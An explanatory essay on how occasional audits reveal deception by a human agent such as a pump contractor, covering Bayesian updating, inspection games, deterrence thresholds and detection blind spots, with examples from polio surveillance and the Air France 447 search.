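# The value of occasional audits for detecting deception by an agent

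## The principal, the agent and the occasional audit

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who knows more about how the task is going and may gain by misreporting it. Principals seldom have the money to check everything, so they check only some of it. For example, a tax authority examines a fraction of returns, a hygiene inspector visits a restaurant a few times a year, and a head office sends someone to count a branch's stock. Economists and game theorists who study occasional audits ask how much the principal should learn from an audit that turns up nothing, and how the prospect of an audit changes what the agent does. The answers depend on each other, because if fear of an audit makes the agent behave well, the audit will find nothing wrong.

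The economist Stephen Ross defined agency in 1973 as one party acting on behalf of another in some domain of decisions. He thought that essentially all contracts contain an element of it, including those between employer and employee and between a state and the people it governs.

A funder pays a contractor to repair village water pumps, one pump a month. At the end of each month the contractor reports that the pump has a new piston and new seals, and sends a bill. The villages are a long drive away, and sending an engineer to open up a pump costs $300, so the funder pays most bills on the contractor's word and sends the engineer only occasionally. Each month is a round, and each visit is an audit, which is a costly check that compares what the agent did or said in one round with the truth. A month without a visit is a silent round, and a visit in which the engineer finds nothing wrong is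 a clean audit. A clean record is a run of months in which no deception comes to light, whether or not the engineer ever visited.

### What the funder cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent chooses, such as whether the contractor fits the new piston or keeps it for resale. The funder can't reliably infer that choice from how the pump performs. A pump with a worn piston should fail sooner, but some well-repaired pumps fail too, and some neglected ones run for years. Arrow made this uncertainty part of the definition because, if the outcome depended only on the agent's action, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

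With hidden information, the funder may see exactly what the contractor did and still not know whether it was right. The contractor has had the pump open and knows whether it needed a new piston or ten minutes' cleaning. The funder sees only the piston on the bill. (The older names for the two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance, and Arrow thought that they really fitted only special cases.)

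Models of audits often contain both hidden action and hidden information. The hidden action is what the contractor does each month, and the hidden information is what type of contractor it is. Modellers usually assume two types: an honest type that never deceives, and a deceptive type that deceives when it benefits from doing so, or at some given rate. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize, the difficulty arises only when interests conflict and nobody can observe actions perfectly. If the contractor cared about the pumps as much as the funder does, the funder would not need to monitor it.

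Not every false bill is a deception, though, because the contractor's mechanic may sincerely believe that he fitted the part. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), the Irish auditing standard on fraud, classifies a misstatement as fraud if the action behind it is intentional and involves deception, and as error if it is unintentional. An engineer who finds an old piston in the pump knows that the bill is false, but needs more evidence, such as a pattern across several pumps, to tell whether it was deliberate. A deceiver, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, also tries to defeat the audit. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026), an accounting firm's guide, lists collusion and falsified documents among the means of concealment. A check that catches nine honest errors in ten may therefore catch far fewer deceptions.

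### The features of an audit

The chance that the funder catches a deceptive contractor in any one month depends on three quantities. The audit probability, *q*, is the chance that the engineer visits in a given month. The deception rate, *s*, is the share of months in which a deceptive contractor cheats, since it may not cheat every month. The sensitivity, *d*, is the chance that an audit of a deceptive round exposes the deception. Their product is the per-round detection probability, *h* = *q* × *s* × *d*. If the engineer visits in a fifth of months and spots four false bills out of five, and the contractor cheats in half of months, *h* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%.

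An audit's sensitivity is easy to overrate. Holmstrom (1979) discussed an earlier model in which monitors detect any shirking with some positive probability, which is optimistic for a deception that the auditor never thought to look for. Agents also respond to what an audit leaves out. If the engineer only checks the pistons, the contractor can economise on the seals. The Academy's paper describes a 1991 model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which agents concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure, as teachers might on test scores.

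An audit can also raise a false alarm about honest work. Many models leave this out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), for instance, assumes that an inspection during a violation always catches it, and cites other work on false alarms and missed violations.

It also matters whether the agent knows when the audit is coming. A pre-announced date invites what Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call "window dressing", in which the agent works hard before the date and slackens afterwards. They note that restaurant hygiene programmes typically rely on random visits, while American aviation rules require one kind of aircraft check every 400 to 600 flight hours. Findings must also have consequences. If the funder discovers an old piston and pays the next bill anyway, the contractor has little reason to fear the next visit.

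The engineer is only one verification channel, a route by which the principal can learn the truth other than the agent's word. When the principal inspects the work itself, it controls the timing and depth of the check but bears the whole cost. A third-party auditor brings expertise that the principal may lack but creates a second agency problem, since the auditor can also skimp or take the contractor's side. Later outcomes, such as a breakdown the following spring, cost almost nothing to observe, but they arrive late and reflect luck as well as the contractor's conduct. A document that the agent cannot forge, such as the piston manufacturer's sales record, is quick and cheap to check but proves only what is on it, in this case that the contractor bought a piston, not that the piston is in the pump.

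There is a theoretical case for using these channels together. In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell separately showed that an optimal contract ties payment to every outcome that may carry information about the agent's actions. The Academy calls this the informativeness principle.

### From a result to a belief

To turn an audit's result into a belief about the contractor, the funder can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

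posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the funder assigns to the contractor being deceptive before seeing the result, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the contractor is deceptive than if it is honest. The word "likelihood" misleads people because it sounds like the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains that it instead expresses how strongly the hypothesis predicts the data.

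Suppose the funder initially thinks that one contractor in five is deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The engineer visits and finds nothing wrong. If there are no false alarms, an honest contractor always passes. A deceptive contractor who cheats in half of all months, and whose cheating the engineer spots 80% of the time, passes with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6, and the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The $300 visit has lowered the probability that the contractor is deceptive only from 20% to about 13%.

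A bad report shifts the funder's belief much further. Suppose the engineer wrongly flags 5% of good repairs. A deceptive contractor then gets a bad report with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, and an honest one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 8.5, which raises the odds of deception from 0.25 to about 2.1. The funder should therefore put the chance that the contractor is deceptive at 68%, which means nearly a third of contractors with such a report would still be honest.

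### Equilibrium, mixed strategies and commitment

The arithmetic above assumed that a deceptive contractor cheats in half of all months whatever the funder does. A real contractor would adjust to the funder's habits, and the funder would adjust in turn. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own.

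Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the simplest version. In the funder's case, suppose a false bill gains the contractor $1,000 but brings a $5,000 penalty if a visit exposes it. A visit costs the funder $300, catching a false bill is worth $3,000 to the funder, and, for simplicity, a visit always exposes a false bill. If the funder visits every month, the contractor never cheats, so the visits waste money and the funder stops. The contractor then cheats, which makes visits worthwhile again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

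The stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, in which each side chooses between its actions at random, with set probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The funder visits with probability 1,000/5,000, or 20%, so a false bill gains the contractor nothing on average. The contractor cheats with probability 300/3,000, or 10%, so a visit just pays for itself on average.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so doubling the penalty leaves the contractor's cheating rate unchanged and halves how often the funder visits. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this a paradox and trace it to the assumption that players are perfectly rational and randomise on purpose. When they simulated finite populations whose members instead copy more successful peers, high penalties did suppress crime, except where inspectors were extremely rare. The equilibrium is therefore probably better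 treated as a benchmark than as a forecast of what any particular contractor will do.

Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit policy. If the funder commits to visiting with probability 21%, a false bill loses the contractor $50 on average, so the contractor stops sending false bills. But the funder then has no reason to pay for the next visit, because it will find nothing, and a contractor who understands this will not believe the promise. The funder therefore needs some device that takes the decision out of its control. In von Stengel's model, a "roulette wheel" with odds the other side can verify determines whether an inspection takes place.

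Von Stengel's model gives the inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can count them. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain, so no inspection ever catches a violation. After the last inspection, he violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he had planned. His record at the last inspection is therefore clean even though he intends to violate later. The inspector still does better than without commitment. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, likewise find that a principal gains by committing to random inspections.

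### Deterrence value and information value

An audit policy has deterrence value if the agent behaves better under it. A single audit has information value if its result can change the principal's decision. Varas and colleagues include both in their model, calling them an incentive role and an informational role. A good audit does not necessarily provide much of both.

Suppose the funder has a second, larger contract to award, in a region where it cannot inspect at all, and will give it to the pump contractor only if the probability that the contractor is deceptive is below 15%. The probability starts at 20%, so without an audit the contractor would not get the job. If a deceptive contractor cheats half the time regardless of audits, one clean audit lowers the probability to 13%, which changes the funder's decision. But if the contractor hears of the visit beforehand and fits the piston that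 month, both types are certain to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the probability stays at 20%, and the funder still does not award the contract. The $300 audit's only benefit is a properly repaired pump.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) build their model around this conflict in *Dynamic Test Design*. An employer can hire an agent, fire him or keep him on probation, and during probation chooses how intensively to test him. The good type always works hard. The bad type can shirk for free or imitate the good type at a cost. Only hard work can produce a pass, and only shirking can produce a fail, so the employer learns something only if the bad type shirks. A stronger test increases the bad type's gain from imitating, and past a certain strength he does imitate and the results stop separating the types. An employer who wants to learn has to keep the test below that strength, a limit Cetemen and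 Dilmé call an "information budget".

Much here depends on the assumption that their principal cares only about hiring the right person and puts no value on effort as such. The pump funder, by contrast, wants working pumps, so a deceptive contractor who repairs them properly for fear of the engineer is as good as an honest one while that fear lasts. Deterrence without information becomes a problem when the funder must at some point rely on the contractor without audits, as in the second contract or after von Stengel's last inspection.

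### What models, experiments and field data can show

Much of the thinking about audits comes from models such as costly state verification, in which a lender pays to check a borrower's results, and reputation games, in which an agent may behave well for a time to earn trust. A model's conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. The Academy concedes that contract theory does not necessarily give definitive or unique answers, and claims only that it helps people think clearly. Arrow observed that a patient and a physician fit the principal-agent model almost perfectly, yet the physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed such gaps partly to social rewards and penalties. A contractor, for example, may fit the piston because he would be ashamed not to. Arrow also pointed to the cost of writing complicated contracts and to forms of evaluation that nobody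 could specify in advance.

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as a model predicts. The experimenter sets the audit probability and the penalty, and can arrange to know whether each report is true, including the unaudited ones. But the stakes are usually small, and participants know they are being studied.

Field data come from audit programmes in which real money and careers are at risk. Cetemen and Dilmé cite work on call centres, public procurement and teacher attendance, where monitoring changed opportunistic behaviour. But outside the laboratory, nobody has a complete list of the deceptions. If the funder's engineer reports ten false bills one year and two the next, with the same number of visits, the contractor may have become more honest or better at hiding false bills. To tell which, the funder needs a separate measure of the truth, such as how long the pumps last.

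## What a clean record proves if the agent's behaviour is fixed

Suppose that a deceptive contractor cheats in a constant share of months, *s*, whatever the funder does, and that cheating in one month does not affect the chance of cheating in the next. If the contractor instead chose when to cheat, a clean record would prove less. The fixed-rate case can be solved exactly, and even there occasional audits justify trust only slowly. All the figures for the pump contractor are calculated from assumed values, not estimated from a real audit programme.

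### How one month changes the odds

As the funder's first visit showed, a clean audit multiplies the odds of deception by the chance that a deceptive contractor passes it, if there are no false alarms. That chance is 1 − *sd*, or 0.6 if the contractor cheats in half the months and the engineer spots 80% of false bills.

A month in which nobody checks multiplies the odds by 1, because both types are certain to get through it, so the funder learns nothing from it. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, derives both rules for an inspector and a firm that may be honest. If λ is the probability that the firm is honest and *a* is the overall probability of a violation, a clean audit raises λ to λ/(1 − *da*), while a period without an audit leaves it unchanged.

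Months without a visit are uninformative only if the timing of visits doesn't depend on the contractor's conduct. If the engineer visits whenever villagers complain, a month without a visit is weak evidence that the contractor is honest, because a deceptive contractor would provoke more complaints.

Somebody at the funder's head office may see a list of exposed frauds but no list of visits, and so know only that nothing came to light in a given month. A deceptive contractor gets through a month unexposed with probability 1 − *h*, where *h* = *qsd*, so a month with no exposed fraud multiplies the odds that the contractor is deceptive by 1 − *h*. This factor is the average of the factors for months with and without a visit, weighted by how often visits happen.

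Using the average audit rate instead of the actual number of audits discards information. Suppose the engineer visits in a tenth of months on average, and 100 months pass without a finding. If head office knows only this average, it should put the chance of deception at 0.4%. If the engineer's diary shows only five visits, the chance rises to 1.9%, and if it shows fifteen, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

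### A hundred months without a finding

Repeating the update *n* times gives the posterior after *n* rounds with no finding, where *p*₀ is the prior:

*p*ₙ = *p*₀(1 − *h*)ⁿ / [*p*₀(1 − *h*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*₀]

The table shows the result for a prior of 20%, with *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8.

| Months without a finding | Visits in 1% of months | Visits in 10% of months | Visits in 20% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
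| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 50 | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.006% |

If visits happen in 1% of months, more than eight years of clean months provide about as much evidence as ten clean months when visits happen in 10% of months. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on the product of *n* and *h*, so only a very long record can make up for a tiny chance of detection.

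The pattern is simpler in logarithms:

ln(odds after *n* rounds) = ln(prior odds) + *n* ln(1 − *h*)

Each clean round lowers the natural log of the odds of deception by about *h*, the probability that a round catches a deceptive agent. The prior sets the starting value. With monthly rounds, the odds halve every 17 months at *h* = 0.04 and every 173 months at *h* = 0.004.

Some models let audits arrive at any moment instead of once a round. If audits would expose a deceptive agent at a rate η per unit of time, then for as long as nothing comes to light the belief *p* follows

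dp/dt = −ηp(1 − p)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so a clean record lowers the principal's estimate of *p* fastest when the principal is most unsure. With η at 0.04 a month, the estimated probability of deception falls by one percentage point a month at 50%, by 0.64 points at 20% and by 0.04 points at 1%.

Epidemiologists use nearly the same calculation to decide when a country is free of a disease. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, tested it on Nigeria, where surveillance found no wild poliovirus between August 2014 and June 2016. They started from even odds that the virus had gone, and estimated that if it was still circulating, surveillance had a 5–9% chance of detecting it in any one month. After 23 months without a detection, they put the probability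 that Nigeria was free of the virus at 85%. (A constant 7% in the formula above gives 84%.) In July 2016 the virus was found in north-eastern Borno state, where it had probably been spreading undetected.

That doesn't refute the method, since something with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. But 23 months without a detection by a national surveillance system was weaker evidence than it sounds. For the next period without detections, which ran until the official declaration of elimination in August 2020, the same calculation gave 98%.

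### Why trust drifts up and occasionally collapses

Before any month begins, the funder's expected posterior equals its prior. For the contractor with a 20% prior and *h* = 0.04, the month has a 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8% chance of producing a finding, which would raise the probability of deception to 100%. Otherwise, the probability falls to 19.35%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 20%.

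This holds for any Bayesian. If the funder expected next month's news to raise its trust on average, it should have raised its trust already. Aboutajdine and Picard (2018), in *Preliminary Investigations for Better Monitoring*, use the same property to prove that an insurer can't lose by learning about the people it audits, if the learning is free.

The average combines two very different outcomes. Over 100 months, there is an 80% chance that the engineer finds no deception and the funder's probability of deception falls to 0.4%, and a 20% chance that the engineer exposes deception and the probability jumps to 100%. Most funders would therefore grow more trusting every month, and so would funders with deceptive contractors until the exposure. If the engineer exposes a deceptive contractor in month 25, the funder's probability of deception will have fallen to about 9% by month 24.

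### The wait for detection and the deceptions along the way

The funder catches a deceptive contractor with probability *h* each month, so detection takes 1/*h* months on average. That is 25 months if the funder visits in 10% of months and 250 if it visits in 1%. The median wait is shorter, because a few contractors who last a long time raise the average. With visits in 10% of months (*h* = 0.04), half of deceptive contractors are caught within 17 months, while 1.7% are still undetected after 100.

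The average number of deceptions in that time is 1/(*qd*), counting the one that the engineer catches. Here that is 1/(0.1 × 0.8), or 12.5 false bills. This average doesn't depend on the deception rate *s*, because each false bill has the same 8% chance of being caught. A contractor that cheats every month takes about a year to send 12.5 false bills, while one that cheats in 2% of months takes about 52 years, if the contract lasts that long.

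The funder's inspection costs do depend on *s*. Catching a deceptive contractor takes 1/(*sd*) visits on average. At $300 per visit, that is 2.5 visits, or $750, if the contractor cheats in half of months, and 62.5 visits, or almost $19,000, if it cheats in 2% of months. More frequent visits catch the contractor sooner and reduce the number of neglected pumps, but they don't change the average number of visits needed.

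### Deceivers who seldom deceive

The calculations so far assumed that the funder knew exactly how often a deceptive contractor would cheat, though not whether this contractor was deceptive. Suppose instead that half of deceptive contractors cheat in 50% of months and the other half in only 2%. After 100 months without a finding, at *q* = 0.1, the probability that the contractor is deceptive is about 10%, not 0.4%. The record nearly rules out a contractor that cheats often, but it is only weak evidence against one that cheats rarely, which would have an 85% chance of producing the same record.

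The chance that next month's bill is false has fallen from 5.2% to 0.3%, because nearly all the deceptive contractors who last this long seldom cheat. That is an excellent result for a funder who pays for one pump at a time, but the 10% figure matters more if the funder is about to entrust the contractor with something where a single deception would be ruinous.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deal with this kind of ignorance in safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. Their assessor doesn't specify a full prior over failure rates, only how much probability falls in each of several ranges. Salako and Muhammad then search all the priors that fit those statements for the one giving the lowest probability of future failure-free operation. When testing has produced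 no failures, the worst-case prior puts the probability within each range as close as possible to one particular failure rate, which is high enough to cause failures later but low enough that testing could plausibly have produced none so far.

Suppose the pump contractor's funder is 80% sure that the contractor is honest and refuses to guess how often a deceptive contractor would cheat. After 100 clean audits, the worst case for the next audit is that a deceptive contractor cheats at a rate that gives each audit about a 1.1% chance of exposing it. Even then, the chance that the next audit exposes cheating is under 0.1%. But if the funder asks whether the contractor is deceptive at all, the worst case is that a deceptive contractor cheats so rarely that 100 clean audits are no evidence either way, and the probability of deception stays at 20%. Salako and Muhammad make the general point that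 a prior is cautious only in relation to a particular claim and a particular set of observations.

The Nigerian polio analysis had the same problem. Nightingale and colleagues had to choose the lowest level of infection to count as continued circulation, and chose one infection per 100,000 in any one district. When they tried one per 10,000, which is easier to detect, the method gave high confidence as early as mid-2015 that the virus had gone, a year before it reappeared.

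### Blind spots

Audits may be unable to detect some deceptions, however often they happen. For example, a contractor might fit a counterfeit piston that the engineer can't distinguish from a real one. Suppose the prior probability that a contractor is deceptive is 20%, and audits can never expose a tenth of deceptive contractors. Then of every 100 contractors, 80 are honest, 18 are deceptive and can be caught, and two are deceptive and can't be. An endless clean record rules out the 18 but leaves the two among the remaining 82, so the posterior probability of deception can't fall below 2.4%. Contractors who can't be caught don't need to be cautious, so they may be sending a false bill every other month.

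The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, had a blind spot of this sort. Two ships spent 31 days listening without success for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later used that failure, and several others, to map where the wreck probably lay. They gave each possible location a starting weight, then updated the weights by the same rule that applies to a clean audit, but with thousands of hypotheses instead of two. After an unsuccessful search, they multiplied each location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one.

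Stone and colleagues estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon, after allowing for damage in the crash. Hearing nothing therefore cut the weight of every location along the ships' tracks by more than three quarters. But the wreck was in the area the ships had covered. When the French investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a full battery, it made no sound, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed.

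They had already suspected that neither beacon worked, and had drawn a second map on that assumption. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas. They later thought they should have treated beacon failure and the wreck's location as linked unknowns and updated their estimates of both after each search. The funder could likewise keep a joint estimate of whether the contractor is honest and whether the engineer can see what a dishonest contractor would do.

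They had taken a similar precaution with the first six days of air and ship searches, which found no debris. They judged that there was a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know, so finding nothing could lower the weight of any location by at most 30% before rescaling. They also capped their estimates of sensor performance at 90%, because manufacturers and operators had been optimistic in the past.

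Repeating the same kind of audit doesn't shrink its blind spots, but testing the audit itself can reveal them. During the later sonar searches, the equipment picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which showed that it would probably have detected an aircraft. Similarly, the funder could put a worn piston in one of its own pumps and see whether the engineer reports it. Routine quality indicators may not reveal a blind spot. In Nigeria, the indicators of surveillance quality stayed above target in the great majority of districts, even though conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible.

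### Contractors who change

An honest contractor may run into debt and start cheating, so old audits lose some of their value. Suppose an honest contractor turns deceptive with probability *i* each month. If *i* is smaller than *h*, the funder's suspicion settles at *i*/*h*, where the monthly risk of a change cancels the reassurance from another clean month.

If *i* is 0.1%, suspicion levels off at 2.5% with visits in 10% of months. With visits in 1% of months it levels off at 25%, so the funder, who began at 20%, should grow slightly more suspicious as the clean months go by. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio surveillance in Australia, derives a similar limit, set by the risk that somebody brings the virus back into the country.

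### False alarms and records that are too good

If the engineer wrongly flags 5% of good repairs, a clean audit is almost as strong evidence of honesty as before, multiplying the odds of deception by 0.605 instead of 0.6. The larger change is that honest contractors can now get bad reports too. With visits in a tenth of months, 39% of them will have at least one within 100 months, so a funder that dismisses contractors at the first bad report will lose many good ones.

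The first bad report left the probability of deception at only 68%, but a second visit is an easy way to check it. A second bad report raises the probability to 95% if its errors are independent of the first's. If the follow-up visits are clean, it takes five of them to bring the probability back below 20%. Nightingale and colleagues could ignore false alarms because health authorities follow up every positive polio result until they have confirmed it.

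False alarms also make it possible for a record to be too good. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with police identity parades. In the experimental figures it uses, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of parades are biased, so that every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from even odds to 95%. After a certain point, each further witness lowers it. Witnesses at a fair parade would probably have disagreed by then, so continued agreement increasingly suggests that the parade was biased.

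The same thing can happen with clean audits. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineer has stopped looking and passes every repair, whether the contractor is honest or deceptive. The probability that the contractor is deceptive falls from 20% to about 0.5% after 12 clean audits, but rises to 3% after 50 and 14% after 100. It rises because a careful engineer who wrongly flags one good repair in 20 would have raised about five false alarms in 100 visits to an honest contractor, so 100 clean audits suggest that the engineer isn't looking.

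The reversal depends on the false alarms. If careful engineers never raised any, careful and careless engineers would file the same reports on an honest contractor, and the funder's suspicion would fall to about 0.25% and stay there. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contains a related result for software. If the outcome of one test may depend on that of the previous test, a cautious assessor must eventually lose confidence as failure-free runs accumulate.

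### The rule of three

All of this requires a prior, which some auditors would rather not name. The rule of three gives a bound without one. If *n* audits find nothing, then with 95% confidence the rate at which audits expose deception is below 3/*n*. This bound is the rate *r* that would produce *n* clean audits in a row only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *r* of roughly 3/*n*, a good approximation once *n* is above about 30.

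Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial turns up no cases of a feared side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975 and can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound reflects how little checking has been done as well as how common the side effect is.

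For the funder, 30 clean audits put the exposure rate below 10%. But the exposure rate is *sd*, not *s*. If the engineer spots 80% of false bills, the contractor could still be cheating in up to 12.5% of months. If the engineer spots only 20%, the contractor could be cheating in up to half of them. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. At one visit every ten months, 30 clean audits would also take 25 years.

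The rule can't show that a contractor is honest, because it doesn't treat honest contractors as a separate type. It assumes every contractor has some rate of deception and gives an upper limit on that rate. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, is similar. After 30 clean audits, it gives a 1 in 32 chance that the next will find deception. The two-type calculation gives far smaller numbers because it assumes from the start that 80% of contractors never deceive. A funder that relies on those numbers should have a reason, independent of the audits, to believe that such contractors exist.

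### What an audit is worth before a decision

Suppose the funder must decide whether to keep the contractor for another term, and can order one audit first. Keeping an honest contractor is worth $10,000 to the funder, keeping a deceptive one costs it $30,000, and dismissing either is worth nothing. Without further information, the funder should keep the contractor if the probability that the contractor is deceptive is below 25%.

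If the prior probability of deception is 20%, retaining the contractor is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 30,000, or $2,000 on average. An audit that exposes a deceptive contractor 40% of the time has an 8% chance of producing a finding, in which case the funder dismisses the contractor and avoids a $30,000 loss. The audit is therefore worth $2,400 on average.

At a prior of 30%, the funder would dismiss the contractor without an audit. The audit is now useful when it finds nothing, because a clean result lowers the probability of deception to 20% and the funder retains the contractor. This makes the audit worth 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 30,000, or $1,600.

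At a prior probability of 50%, the audit is worth nothing because the funder dismisses the contractor whatever the engineer reports. A clean result lowers the probability to 37.5%, which is a larger drop in percentage points than at 20%, but 37.5% is still too high for the funder to keep the contractor.

The audit's value peaks at $3,000 when the prior is 25%, where the funder is indifferent between keeping and dismissing the contractor. A visit costs $300, so it is worth ordering at any prior between 2.5% and about 35%. False alarms raise the lower end of this range. If the engineer wrongly flags 5% of good repairs, then at priors under about 4% the funder would keep the contractor even after a bad report, so the audit has no information value.

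A funder at 50% can still gain from auditing if it plans three audits as a set. Two clean audits would leave the probability just above 25%, but three would lower it to 18%, which is low enough to retain the contractor. The set is worth $1,760 and costs $900. A single audit is worth nothing by itself, so a funder that values audits one at a time would not audit at all.

### An insurer that audits to learn

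An audit may simply help the auditor decide whether to audit again. In Aboutajdine and Picard's model, an insurer receives claims through service providers, such as car repairers or opticians, who certify that the claims are valid. A dishonest provider certifies an invalid claim with probability *p*_D. An honest one does so only by mistake, with a lower probability *p*_H. Auditing a claim costs *c*. If the claim is invalid, the audit saves the insurer the claim's value, which the model sets at 1. The provider pays no fine. An audit shows whether a claim is invalid but not whether the provider knew, so honest mistakes act as false alarms.

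An insurer with only one period to think about audits a provider when the expected saving covers the cost. That happens if the probability that the provider is dishonest is at least

π* = (*c* − *p*_H) / (*p*_D − *p*_H)

If there is a second period, the insurer should audit some providers below this threshold, even though it expects to lose money on those audits, because the results will help it choose whom to audit next. Aboutajdine and Picard plot an example in which *p*_D is 0.9, *p*_H is 0.1, *c* is 0.5 and both periods count equally. Their formulas give a threshold of 50% for a single period and about 37% for the first of two.

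Suppose the insurer thinks a provider is dishonest with probability 40%. A claim from this provider is invalid 42% of the time, and auditing it loses 0.08 on average. But if the audit finds the claim invalid, the probability of dishonesty rises to 86%, and auditing the provider again next period earns an expected 0.29. Since there is a 42% chance of this happening, the second audit adds an expected gain of 0.12, which is more than the initial loss. This argument for auditing fails if the prior is below 10%, because even an invalid claim would leave the probability of dishonesty under the 50% threshold, and the insurer would not audit the provider next time. Aboutajdine and Picard compare the insurer to a gambler facing several slot machines, who sometimes plays one that looks inferior to find out whether it is. The result also holds when claims vary in size, except that the insurer needs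 less suspicion to justify auditing a larger claim.

They therefore advise auditing most heavily at the beginning of a relationship, when the information can still improve later decisions. This advice assumes that fraud rates are fixed, which they call the most important assumption to relax in future work. A dishonest optician who knew that insurers audit newcomers hardest could certify only valid claims for the first year.

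## How often an audit must come to make honesty pay

So far the contractor's cheating rate has been fixed. But a contractor who knows the funder's audit policy can weigh the gain from a false bill against the risk, and the funder can set the policy accordingly.

Suppose first that the funder cannot check a pump. It pays $400 for a month when the pump needed only cleaning and $1,400 for a month when the contractor fitted a new piston, which costs the contractor $1,000. The payment can depend only on the bill, so a contractor who cares only about money bills for a piston every month and never fits one. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but also any reason to buy pistons. An audit helps because it lets the payment depend on what is inside the pump.

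### The deterrence threshold

Let *g* be the contractor's gain from an undetected false bill, here $1,000. If an audit exposes the bill, the funder takes back the $1,000 and adds a fine, *f*. Since an audit comes with probability *q* and exposes a false bill with probability *d*, a false bill earns (1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdf* on average. An honest bill earns nothing extra. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating if *q* is no lower than

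*q*\* = *g* / [*d*(*g* + *f*)]

If the engineer spots 80% of false bills, a $9,000 fine gives a threshold of 12.5%, or one visit every eight months. A $99,000 fine lowers it to 1.25%, or one visit every six or seven years. (The $5,000 penalty in the funder's first inspection problem covered both the repayment and a $4,000 fine. The threshold there was 20% because the engineer never missed anything. At 80% sensitivity it is 25%.)

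With no fine, the threshold is 1/*d*, or 125%, which no funder can reach. A contractor who only has to repay what he stole will cheat even if the engineer comes every month, because she misses one false bill in five.

The threshold also depends on how much the contractor can gain by cheating. With a $9,000 fine, the funder needs to visit in only 2.7% of months to deter him from skipping $200 of seals, but in 31% of months to deter him from skipping $3,000 of pipe. Visiting in 12.5% of months will therefore deter him from skipping the seals but not the pipe.

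Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention two real penalties that fit the formula. Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, a 4.8% chance of being caught is enough to make paying worthwhile. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover, so even if the whole turnover were profit, the chance of being caught would need to be only 10% to 20% to deter them. When a principal and an agent deal repeatedly, the main penalty is often dismissal, and *f* is then what the agent would have earned by staying.

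### Rare audits and heavy penalties

If a tenfold increase in the penalty deters as much as a tenfold increase in audits, and penalties cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to audit very rarely and punish very heavily. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, made this argument for law enforcement in general. He added up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the probability of conviction and the size of punishment that minimise the total. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses, the number of offences depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Society can then halve the probability, double the punishment and save on police without any rise in crime. By the same reasoning, it can keep doing this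 until the probability is close to zero.

For the pump funder, a visit costs $300, so deterring the contractor costs $37.50 a month with the $9,000 fine and $3.75 a month with the $99,000 fine. (Becker lets an offender keep the gain when caught, so his threshold is *g*/(*df*), which makes little difference when fines are large.)

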